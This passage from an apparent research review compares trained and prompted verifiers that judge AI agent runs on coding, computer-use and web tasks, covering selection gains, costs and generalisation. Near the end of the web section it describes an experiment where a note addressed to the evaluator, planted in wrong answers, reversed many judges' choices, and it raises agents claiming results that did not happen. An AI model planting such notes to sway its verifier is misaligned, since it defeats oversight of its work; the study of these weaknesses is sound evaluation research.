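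The oracle rate for SWE-RM's runs is missing, but it can't exceed 100%, so SWE-RM closed at least 21% of the gap on Flash's runs and at least 23% on Max's. Better evidence for SWE-RM is that it beat every other method on the same runs. The SWE-Gym verifier's choices did worse than a single attempt for both agents. Shum and colleagues also tested runs by a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, where SWE-RM's choices solved 48.8% of the tasks, compared with 41.6% to 44.6% for the other methods.

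The prompted judge gained only 0.4 of an available 6.7 points on MiniMax-M2.7's runs, or about two of 34 tasks. Selection matters only on tasks where the three attempts had different outcomes. A perfect judge would gain two thirds of a task over a random pick if one attempt succeeded, and one third if two did. A gain of 34 tasks therefore requires between 50 and 100 tasks with mixed outcomes, and on those the judge did barely better than a random pick. Repeated measurements varied by about a point, so the true gain could be zero. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash's runs, the judge gained 1.7 points, about three times the reported variation.

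The same judging method did slightly better on a mixed set of runs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, the selected runs solved 78.2%, and perfect selection would have solved 84.4%, so the judge closed 25% of the gap. But someone with access to all three models could run only Opus, which solved 76.8%. Against that baseline, the judge closed 18% of the gap.

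### The gap narrows as agents improve

A task adds to the gap only if the agent solves it sometimes but not always. A better agent has more tasks that it solves on every attempt, and selection can't improve the result on those. The table shows the gap as the oracle rate minus the single-attempt rate. The figures for the two Qwen agents are from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*.

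| Agent | Attempts | Single attempt | Oracle | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym's 32B agent | 16 | 20.6% | 42.8% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 51.4% | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 65.6% | 26.0 points |
| DeepSWE | 16 | 42.2% | 71.0% | 28.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 80.6% | 8.0 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 6.7 points |

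Among agents that solve between 20% and 42% of the tasks, the gap between one attempt and the best attempt doesn't shrink with ability. The gap is much smaller for the two strongest agents, but they had only three attempts, and some of the difference would disappear with sixteen. Some would remain, because an agent that solves 75.5% of tasks in one attempt can gain at most 24.5 points.

In practice, selection has even less room to improve results, because an agent's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. If MiniMax-M2.7 had the same 75.5% chance of solving each task, three independent attempts would solve 98.5% of the tasks at least once. They actually solved 82.2%. Selection can't help with the other 17.8%, where all three attempts failed. Some of those tasks probably have tests that reject correct patches.

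False passes in the tests raise the oracle rate. An error of a few tasks hardly matters when the gap is 140 tasks, but it may matter a lot when the gap is 34. The gap would probably be larger on a harder benchmark such as SWE-bench Pro, where even strong agents solve fewer tasks.

### What selection costs

Choosing among k runs costs at least k times as much as a single run, but the runs can happen in parallel, so the user needn't wait much longer. Pan and colleagues put the cost of a SWE-bench task at $1 or more with the frontier models of 2024. At $1 per run, using their verifier to choose among sixteen attempts would cost about $132 for each additional task solved. This cost rises quickly with the number of attempts. Going from eight to sixteen attempts raised their success rate by 2.2 points, or about 364 extra runs per additional task. Both Pan and colleagues and Wang describe the gains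 as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of attempts adds about the same number of points.

In experiments by Zou and colleagues, generating and judging three runs cost 3.5 times as much as a single run with MiniMax-M2.7 and 4.19 times as much with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Judging DeepSeek's three runs therefore cost more than generating a fourth.

A trained verifier that reads whole runs can also use a lot of compute, because it has to process all of their text again. DeepSWE's runs average about 52,000 tokens, so scoring sixteen takes roughly 830,000. This scoring is the first step of DeepSWE's hybrid pipeline and discards half of the runs. Writing tests for the later steps brings verification to about 1,035,000 tokens per task, compared with about 850,000 for generating the runs. Comparing token counts somewhat overstates the compute used for verification, because DeepSWE's verifier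 has 14 billion parameters and its agent has 32 billion.

LatentSift reduces this cost by reusing numbers that the agent's model has already computed. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Han, Jin and colleagues saved the hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs. For a new run, LatentSift takes the average hidden state of each step and measures how far it is from the nearest saved state of either kind:

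margin = distance to the nearest failed state − distance to the nearest successful state

A positive margin means the step looks more like one from a successful run. LatentSift calculates margins separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it receives, and gives later steps more weight. It then ranks attempts at the same task on each measure and takes each attempt's lowest rank, so an attempt has to do well on all of them. It averages this with the rank from a small trained scorer that also reads hidden states, and keeps the top half. Because it only ranks attempts within a task, it can't gain by recognising easy tasks.

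The rest of the pipeline stays the same, except that the verifier now reads only the attempts left after test filtering. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the DeepSWE agent.

| Attempts | Original pipeline | With LatentSift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 8 | 57.1% | 56.9% |
| 12 | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| 16 | 59.3% | 60.1% |

With sixteen attempts, LatentSift cut the tokens used for verification by 62%, to about 392,000 per task, and solved about four more tasks. The gain in solved tasks is too small to show that it selects better, but it selects about as well with much less compute. It needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API don't usually provide.

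Han, Jin and colleagues also measured how often a filter keeps at least one correct attempt when there is one. Their percentages imply that about 351 of the 500 tasks had a correct attempt among the sixteen, an oracle rate of about 70%. LatentSift, the first filter, kept a correct attempt on about 343 of these, and a filter that discarded half the attempts at random kept one on about 327. The complete pipeline solved about 300, so LatentSift lost about 8 solvable tasks and the later stages lost about 43. Choosing among the last few attempts seems harder than discarding the first half, because most solvable tasks have several correct attempts. If a single attempt solved 42.2% of the tasks, as in Together AI's measurement, the pipeline closed about 64% of the gap between one attempt and the best attempt.

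A simple rule, keeping the half of the attempts with the fewest steps, can also be a good first filter. On runs by R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter agent, it led to 47.6% of tasks solved, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift and 46.6% for the original verifier. On DeepSWE's runs, it did worse than both, at 58.4%.

### Choosing actions instead of runs

Zou and colleagues avoid generating complete extra runs. Their 4-billion-parameter model, SWE-Verifier, scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, SWE-Verifier scores them too, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The model learned from scores that GPT-5.6 gave to competing actions after seeing their results, but when guiding an agent it has to predict an action's results.

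| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | MiniMax-M2.7: cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Prompted judge, three runs | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Agent's own model compares actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| SWE-Verifier before training | 76.9% | 1.20× | 73.6% | 1.17× |
| SWE-Verifier | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

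SWE-Verifier compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, or one or two per run. On DeepSeek's runs, it gained as much as the prompted judge at about a quarter of the total cost, not counting the compute that SWE-Verifier itself uses. Most of the gain was there before training, which mainly reduced the number of comparisons. Zou and colleagues chose the score cut-off for MiniMax on 202 of the same 500 tasks, so that result may be slightly optimistic, but they didn't tune the cut-off for DeepSeek.

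Comparing actions more often didn't help. On the 202 tasks, MiniMax alone solved 68.5%. One version of SWE-Verifier raised this to 72.3% when it intervened at 0.5% of steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when it intervened at every step. Each comparison is another chance to pick an overrated action, just as each extra run is another chance to pick an overrated patch. Telling the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals, and asking it for varied ones, hurt most, lowering MiniMax's success rate from 75.5% to about 70% in single trials on all 500 tasks.

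For agents on live websites, choosing among actions is often the only safe option, and the gains from Web-Shepherd and GUI-Shepherd described earlier came from choosing this way. These gains can't be compared with an oracle rate, because nobody knows how a run would have ended if the agent had taken one of the rejected actions. Choosing among complete runs is still possible on a website copy that can be reset, or for tasks that only look up information. But a gain measured on a resettable copy is weak evidence for purchases and bookings, where the agent gets one attempt.

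## Do trained verifiers beat prompted frontier models on the same transcripts?

On computer-use runs, the best prompted frontier models are a few percentage points more accurate than OS-Shepherd, a trained verifier, but they cost 30 to 75 times as much. In coding, Dockerless scored higher than GPT-5.4 when both could read the human fix, but the scoring method favoured Dockerless. Instructions also matter, since a carefully designed rubric cut the share of failed web runs that a judge accepted from more than 25% to 8% with the same underlying model.

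### Coding patches

Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless, four older trained verifiers and four prompted models on the same 776 runs. SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 of them, and the other 276 came from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which has issues from projects in several programming languages. Half of the runs from each benchmark had passed the hidden tests. Several models produced the runs, half in OpenHands and half in another scaffold, SWE-agent.

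The table gives the AUC of each verifier. For the older trained verifiers, the input column lists what their developers built them to read.

| Verifier | Kind | Input | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | trained | issue, human fix, patch, repository | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| DeepSWE | trained | run and patch | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| R2E-Gym | trained | run and patch | 0.643 | 0.551 |
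| SWE-Gym | trained | run | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| OpenHands critic | trained | run | 0.486 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompted | issue, human fix, patch | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 | prompted | issue, human fix, patch | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | prompted | issue, human fix, patch | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | prompted | issue, human fix, patch | 0.694 | 0.585 |

The OpenHands critic here is the 2026 model that learned from a rubric and real-world outcomes, not the 2025 critic that scores every action.

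All four prompted models beat the older trained verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, but they were shown the human fix, so they could compare each patch with a known correct answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured how much a reference answer can help on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to maths, reasoning, coding and knowledge questions. Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, picked the correct answer in 66.6% of pairs without a reference and in 88.0% when it could check each answer against one written by GPT-5.6. The benefit is probably smaller for patches, since two correct patches can look very different, but it could easily account for a lead of nine points.

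The older trained verifiers also started from older and smaller models than GPT-5.4. SWE-RM, the strongest of them in the selection experiments by Shum and colleagues, isn't in the table. On the multilingual runs, the DeepSWE verifier scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. We therefore can't tell from the table whether trained verifiers or prompted frontier models would judge better on a new issue that nobody has fixed yet.

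Dockerless and the prompted models all had the fix, so they are easier to compare. Without searching the repository, Dockerless gets the same three inputs as the prompted models, and its AUC on SWE-bench Verified is 0.783. That is 2.4 points above GPT-5.4, a gap that could be chance on 500 runs. Searching the repository widens the lead to 5.1 points.

Even this lead may come partly from the output format. The prompted models answered only 0 or 1, while Dockerless returned a graded score, which usually gives a higher AUC. Suppose a judge scores two successful runs 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed runs 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four success–failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. If the judge reports only whether each score is above 0.5, it accepts one success and one failure, and its AUC drops to 0.5.

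We can estimate the size of this effect. Assume that a judge's underlying scores follow one bell curve for successes and another of the same width for failures, and that the judge accepts every run above the midpoint. If a is the judge's accuracy on a set with equal numbers of both, then:

AUC with graded scores = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-5.4's 0.759 becomes about 0.84, which is higher than Dockerless's 0.810. On the multilingual runs, the best prompted model, Kimi-K2.5, goes from 0.639 to about 0.69, which is still below Dockerless's 0.721. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better. It does mean that the comparison on SWE-bench Verified is too close to call.

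A test without the human fix would be more useful for choosing among attempts. But the selection results described earlier, such as those of *LLM-as-a-Verifier* for a prompted judge and DeepSWE for a trained verifier, don't show how the two kinds would compare on the same attempts, because they come from different runs by agents of very different strength.

The evidence that training improves a small model is clearer. Training raised the share of failures caught by Hu and Chong's 30-billion-parameter model from almost none to 64%. A team that can run only a model of this size therefore has good reason to train it.

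### Computer-use runs

The comparison by Sun and colleagues is the fairest of these because OS-Shepherd and all 27 prompted models received the same input: the instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. None of the models could use tools, and people labelled every run.

The table shows a selection of the results. "Hard" refers to OSReward-Hard, the subset of mostly disputed runs.

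| Model | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard: accuracy | Hard: balanced accuracy | Cost of judging all 1,019 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% | about $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% | $45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 68.1% | not stated |
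| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 65.2% | under $3 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (trained) | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 61.9% | $1.36 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 85.9% | 95.5% | 79.2% | 54.8% | 62.9% | not stated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 59.5% | 56.2% | not stated |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 53.9% | not stated |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 50.2% | not stated |

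Nine of the 27 prompted models were more accurate than OS-Shepherd-9B on the full set. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, judged about 37 more runs correctly than OS-Shepherd-9B. On the hard subset, Opus led by almost eight points in balanced accuracy, but it was no more accurate than a rule that rejects every run.

Gemini 3 Flash is a more interesting comparison for OS-Shepherd because it costs only about twice as much. The two models made nearly the same number of mistakes on the full set, but the mistakes were different. OS-Shepherd accepted about 81 failed runs and rejected 59 successful ones, while Gemini accepted about 117 failed runs and rejected only 15 successful ones. Gemini had the higher balanced accuracy on both sets.

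Sun and colleagues emphasise that OS-Shepherd is more accurate than similarly priced models on the hard subset, but 70% of those runs are failures, which favours a strict judge. Training made OS-Shepherd much stricter, which is useful if accepting a failed run does serious harm, but the prompted model separates successes from failures slightly better. A different cut-off might give the prompted model much of the same strictness, though it would need to output a graded score instead of a pass/fail verdict.

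The main weakness of the prompted models is leniency. Accepting an incomplete task made up at least 48% of each model's errors. Qwen3-VL-30B, an extreme case, accepted almost all of the successes, but also more than half of the failures in the full set and 98.5% of the failures in the hard subset. A few prompted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are strict instead, so a prompted model won't necessarily err towards acceptance.

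Newer models are less lenient. GPT-4o caught 69% of the failures in the full set and 17% of those in the hard subset, while GPT-5.5 caught 88% and 68%. Users of a prompted judge get this kind of improvement by switching to the new model, whereas a trained verifier stays the same until someone retrains it. Extra reasoning helps less. Sun and colleagues found that it added a few points for the weakest model and almost nothing for the best ones.

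The frontier models were also better at grading how well an agent had completed a task. For each kind of rating, Sun and colleagues averaged recall across the levels. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% on whether the agent's actions matched the request and 68.2% on efficiency, compared with 44.1% and 54.0% for OS-Shepherd-9B. Giving every run the same rating would score 50% and 33%. Even GPT-5.5 is therefore not a dependable check on whether an agent did something unwanted.

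The cost difference matters most in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest experiment of 200 updates, each using 16 tasks with 16 runs per task, would require 51,200 verdicts. By their estimates, these would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, although their figure of $100 for the full set with Opus implies about $5,000.

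### Web runs judged from text

AgentRewardBench (2025) tested prompted judges against expert labels on its 1,302 web runs. Rosset and colleagues report that no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

Subramanian used 292 of these runs to compare newer prompted models with decision models. A decision model reads a text and some questions about it, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Of the decision models, Kev-4B and pplx-decider 1.2 have openly licensed weights, while Jev 1.14 is a closed commercial model. All three are general-purpose models rather than verifiers fine-tuned on labelled agent runs, but like most trained coding verifiers, they return a score in a single pass.

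Every model received the goal, the list of steps with the agent's shortened reasoning, and part of the final page's accessibility tree, but no screenshots. The experts had marked 92 of the runs as successes and 200 as failures. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Model | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
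| Kev-4B | 81 | 43 | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 65 | 19 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 0.921 |
| Jev 1.14 | 49 | 7 | 87.5% | 53.3% | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 58 | 17 | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 50 | 6 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |

Kev-4B found the most successes, but it also accepted the most failures. It had the highest F1 score, an average of precision and recall, but this came from its lenient cut-off. When Subramanian raised the cut-off until Kev-4B was about as precise as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall dropped to 29.3% (27 of the 92 successes), while GPT-5.6 found 60.

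One decision model, pplx-decider, did not have this problem. It had about the same AUC as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and its difference from Claude Opus 5.5 was within the margin of error. Choosing the right small model can therefore matter more than choosing between a score and written reasoning.

All four prompted configurations exceeded 70% precision, and they were strict rather than lenient. Better models probably explain some of the change since 2025, but Subramanian also used a subset of the runs and different instructions. The missing screenshots may also have contributed, because a careful judge might reject a run if the only evidence of success was in an image. The same family of models can therefore look lenient on one benchmark and strict on another, so it is worth checking a judge on a few hundred labelled runs of the kind it will judge.

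No model was good at detecting side effects. Only 19 of the runs had any, and Kev-4B never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so it reported none. All the models reliably detected when agents repeated themselves.

Small models may also be easier to mislead. Subramanian took pairs of written answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed 32.2% of Kev-4B's correct choices but at most 2.3% of those by the GPT-5.6 and Claude models. It reversed 77.3% for a prompted Qwen model of the same size as Kev-4B and almost none for the best decision models, so neither small size nor single-pass scoring alone determines how easily a model is misled. Agent runs contain a lot of text written by the agent, which might mislead a verifier in the same way, but Subramanian did not test such notes in agent runs.

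### What careful prompting achieves

The prompted judges so far received one set of instructions and answered once. Rosset and colleagues instead spent three weeks and 32 experiments building the Universal Verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. It judges a web run in several stages:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. This prevents it from tailoring the criteria to what the agent did.
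2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions, then scores them again with the evidence from the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that didn't happen.
4. It looks for side effects that the criteria didn't cover, such as an unrequested product in the shopping cart.
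5. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Most of the work went into avoiding bad criteria. Models often invent requirements that the user never stated, which penalises agents that did the task. They also write overlapping criteria, so an agent loses points several times for one early mistake. Some requirements are conditional. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when the shop has no organic ones, an agent shouldn't lose points for failing to buy both. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

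They compared the result with the judges from the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks. WebVoyager's judge uses the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. Online-Mind2Web's judge, called WebJudge, uses the actions and a selection of relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. The Universal Verifier uses the actions, the final answer and the screenshots it selects for each criterion.

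The table measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each accept half of the runs at random, they agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Each table cell lists κ, the share of failures accepted, and the share of successes rejected, in that order.

| Judge | Underlying model | 140 runs labelled by Rosset and colleagues' own annotators | 106 runs labelled by outside annotators |
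|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31, 45%, 24% | 0.13, 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43, 10%, 44% | 0.36, 28%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44, 22%, 33% | 0.26, 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33, 7%, 57% | 0.31, 26%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64, 1%, 32% | 0.58, 8%, 31% |

The outside annotators' labels on the 106 runs are a better test than the 140 runs, which Rosset and colleagues used repeatedly to measure their progress. The Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with a κ of 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.57.

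Switching the other judges to GPT-5.2 made them much less lenient, but they still accepted more than a quarter of the failures among the 106 runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted 8%. Its design therefore makes a real difference, though κ somewhat overstates it. Based on the published error rates, only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded, and a stricter judge agrees with the labels more often when most runs fail. The Universal Verifier's balanced accuracy is about 81%, compared with 77% for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2. With so few successes, one or two runs could change that difference noticeably.

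All of these runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and the comparison didn't include a trained verifier. It shows how far prompting can go, but not whether a prompted verifier would beat a trained one like OS-Shepherd. The Universal Verifier also needs many model calls per run, so using it as a training reward would take a lot of compute.

Rosset and colleagues also asked an AI coding agent to write the prompts from scratch, using their design principles. The agent reached about 70% of the expert version's quality in 5% of the time, but its changes were mostly small, and it missed the larger structural ideas. When it started from the expert's prompts, it improved on them. A team that can't spend three weeks writing prompts could probably get a decent judge this way if it has labelled runs to measure progress.

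### Learning the instructions from labelled runs

Labelled runs can also improve a prompted judge without changing its weights. Quinn and colleagues used a method called RubricForge to train only the text of the judge's rubric. The judge applies the current rubric to labelled runs, and a model reads the results and rewrites the rubric. After repeating these steps, the researchers keep the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of validation runs. The final rubric is ordinary text that a person can read and edit.

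A 7-billion-parameter model served as both the agent and the judge. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the judge accepted 17.3% of failed runs (9 of 52) with a general-purpose rubric and 11.5% (6 of 52) with the learned rubric. The learned rubric corrected three mistakes and introduced none, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248).

On WebShop, an online-shop simulation with graded results, the learned rubric ranked runs slightly better (rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.37), but its scores were further from the true ones. The method is cheap and promising, but three runs are very little evidence, and the study doesn't show how it would affect a frontier model. Fine-tuning did much more to make OS-Shepherd's base model less lenient.

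### Accuracy, volume and the cost of a mistake

Which kind is preferable depends on what a wrong verdict costs. Suppose someone wants to filter 1,000 computer-use runs by an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. If the error rates from OSReward hold, the results would be:

| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 273 | 78 | 78% | about $100 |
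| OS-Shepherd-9B | 260 | 98 | 73% | $1.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 290 | 141 | 67% | under $3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 299 | 376 | 44% | not stated |

For 1,000 runs, Opus is probably worth the $100, since the runs themselves may well have cost more to produce. Gemini 3 Flash makes sense if successful runs are scarce and the user can tolerate more bad examples. For a million runs, Opus would cost about $100,000, while OS-Shepherd would cost about $1,300 and its precision is only five points lower.

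Training a verifier also costs money. At GPT-5.5's price, the labels that Sun and colleagues collected would have cost roughly $14,000. OS-Shepherd saves about 4.3 cents per run compared with GPT-5.5, so a team that had to buy such labels would recover that cost after about 330,000 runs, or six to seven reinforcement learning experiments of the size described earlier. This estimate excludes the cost of collecting the runs and training the model. A team whose tasks resemble those in OSReward can avoid all these costs by using the trained model, which is public.

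You can also combine the two by having Opus check only the runs that OS-Shepherd accepts. In the example above, that is 358 of the 1,000 runs, and checking them would cost about $35. If the two models made independent mistakes, about 11 of the 248 runs that both accepted would be failures, for a precision of 96%. The real precision would be lower because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes. The check also can't recover the 40 successes that OS-Shepherd rejected.

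Subramanian tested a similar idea on written answers by having a decision model, pplx-decider, send its least certain cases to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judging how well answers follow instructions, pplx-decider matched the accuracy of Opus alone while sending it 17% of the cases. On JudgeBench, it sent 41% and was still 2.9 points less accurate than Opus alone. Long agent runs may be closer to JudgeBench, where judges have to check whether an answer is correct, so the savings would probably be smaller than on LLMBar.

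## Does a verifier still work on new agents, scaffolds and repositories?

Coding verifiers judge runs nearly as well when only the agent changes. In one experiment, a verifier trained only on Claude's runs judged Qwen's runs about as well as one trained on Qwen's own. Results are much less stable when several things change at once. The SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 in one set of tests and 0.61 in another. On computer-use runs, OS-Shepherd remained strict on three outside benchmarks, but there is less evidence that it still judged runs better there.

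### What a test set can show

Researchers usually test a verifier on runs that it didn't see in training, but what this shows depends on how those runs differ from the training runs. Hu and Chong, for example, tested SWE-Critix on held-out issues, but these came from the same collections as the training issues, and a single agent in a single scaffold produced both the training and test runs. This kind of split can show whether a verifier has memorised particular issues, but not whether it would work for another agent, scaffold or repository.

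| What is new | Evidence | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Shum and colleagues: a verifier trained on Claude's runs judges Qwen's, and SWE-RM judges an agent it never saw | all test runs use one scaffold and one benchmark |
| Scaffold | Zeng and colleagues: half of the test runs come from SWE-agent | no separate result for each scaffold |
| Repository | both studies: training and test tasks come from different collections | no separate results for familiar and unfamiliar repositories |
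| Programming language | Zeng and colleagues: verifiers trained on Python projects judge runs in other languages | prompted models also did worse on those runs |
| Website or platform | Sun and colleagues: OS-Shepherd on three outside benchmarks | some training runs used the same sites or set-ups |

The SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers lost 0.04 to 0.09 AUC on the multilingual runs. The four prompted models, which had no training on labelled Python runs, lost 0.07 to 0.16, so the multilingual runs are probably harder for any judge.

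### A new policy model

Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on three sets of runs, all on SWE-rebench tasks. The on-policy verifiers learned from runs by the agent they would later judge, either Qwen3-Coder-Flash or the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The off-policy verifier learned only from Claude Sonnet 4's runs. The third set mixed on-policy and off-policy runs.

| Measure | On-policy | Off-policy | Mixed |
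|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Flash | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| AUC, Max | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Calibration error, Flash | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Calibration error, Max | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| Best-of-32, Flash | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Best-of-32, Max | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

Only the off-policy verifier was tested on a new agent, and it did almost as well as the on-policy ones. Its AUC was 0.007 lower on Flash's runs and 0.001 higher on Max's, and the runs it picked solved two fewer tasks out of 500 for each agent. Its scores were better calibrated than the on-policy verifier's on Flash's runs but less well calibrated on Max's.

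Training the verifier on the mixed set gave the highest AUC for both agents, but the runs it picked for Max solved four fewer tasks than those picked after on-policy training. Shum and colleagues conclude that mixed training helps a verifier generalise. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the mixed set includes runs by the agents under test. A direct test would train the verifier on runs from two agents and have it judge runs from a third.

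The differences are also small compared with other variation in the study. In a separate comparison of data sources, another verifier trained only on SWE-rebench had an AUC of 0.814 on Flash's runs and 0.774 on Max's, which is 0.010 and 0.023 higher than the mixed verifier in the table. The separately tested verifier probably also learned from several agents. If so, the amount of data or chance can produce differences of about 0.02.

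The finished SWE-RM was tested on an agent whose runs were not in its training data, the open model OpenHands-LM-32B. Its AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.783 on Flash's runs and 0.768 on Max's, and its calibration error rose from about 0.05 to 0.08. The older SWE-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers also had their lowest AUCs on OpenHands-LM-32B, so its runs are probably harder to judge, and SWE-RM's worse results may not be due to the agent being new.

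SWE-RM's advantage in selection was smaller on OpenHands-LM-32B, however. Its picks solved more tasks than the DeepSWE verifier's by 8.8 points on Flash's runs, 8.4 on Max's and 4.2 on OpenHands-LM-32B's. SWE-RM was trained on runs by Flash and Max, which may explain some of its larger lead there, but the small loss in the off-policy experiment suggests that this effect is minor. The lead may instead have shrunk because OpenHands-LM-32B's runs left less room for selection to help.

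### Stronger agents

OpenHands-LM-32B is weaker than the agents SWE-RM learned from. Even when SWE-RM picked among its runs, it solved fewer tasks (48.8%) than Flash did in a single attempt (51.6%). People will more often need a verifier for a newer, stronger agent, and the best evidence on that case comes from the older verifiers.

SWE-Gym trained its verifier partly on runs by its own agent, which solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among 16 of that agent's runs raised the rate by 11.4 points. Using it to choose among 32 runs by other agents lowered the rate, compared with a single attempt, by 0.4 points for Flash and 1.6 points for Max. The DeepSWE verifier raised the solve rate by more than ten points on DeepSWE's own runs, but it raised Flash's by only 1.6 points and lowered Max's by 0.8.

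Run length can explain only part of this. The SWE-Gym verifier accepts 32,000 tokens, which is too few for most of these runs. The DeepSWE verifier accepts 76,000, enough for at least 88% of the runs in the length experiment by Shum and colleagues, but it still didn't choose better than chance for Max.

Part of the difficulty probably comes from the strong agent's runs themselves. Every verifier in the ablations had a lower AUC on Max's runs than on Flash's, by 0.03 to 0.06. Even the on-policy verifiers reached 0.785 on Flash after learning from Flash, but 0.727 on Max after learning from Max. A strong agent's failures may look more like successes because it edits the right file, makes a sensible change and passes a test it wrote. More of its failures may also be correct patches that the hidden tests reject. In either case, training on the new agent's runs would not be enough to restore the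 old accuracy.

### New collections of tasks

The comparison of data sources includes a verifier tested on a different kind of task from those it was trained on. The SWE-smith verifier was trained only on planted bugs, while every SWE-bench Verified task is a real issue.

| Training tasks | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.774 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
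| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.736 | 58.4% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.742 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.772 | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 0.762 | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 0.765 | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| All three | 0.807 | 0.766 | 61.2% | 71.8% |

A verifier trained only on planted bugs picked a correct run on fourteen fewer tasks for Flash and nine fewer for Max than one trained on SWE-rebench. It still chose better than chance, so much of what it learned applies to real issues.

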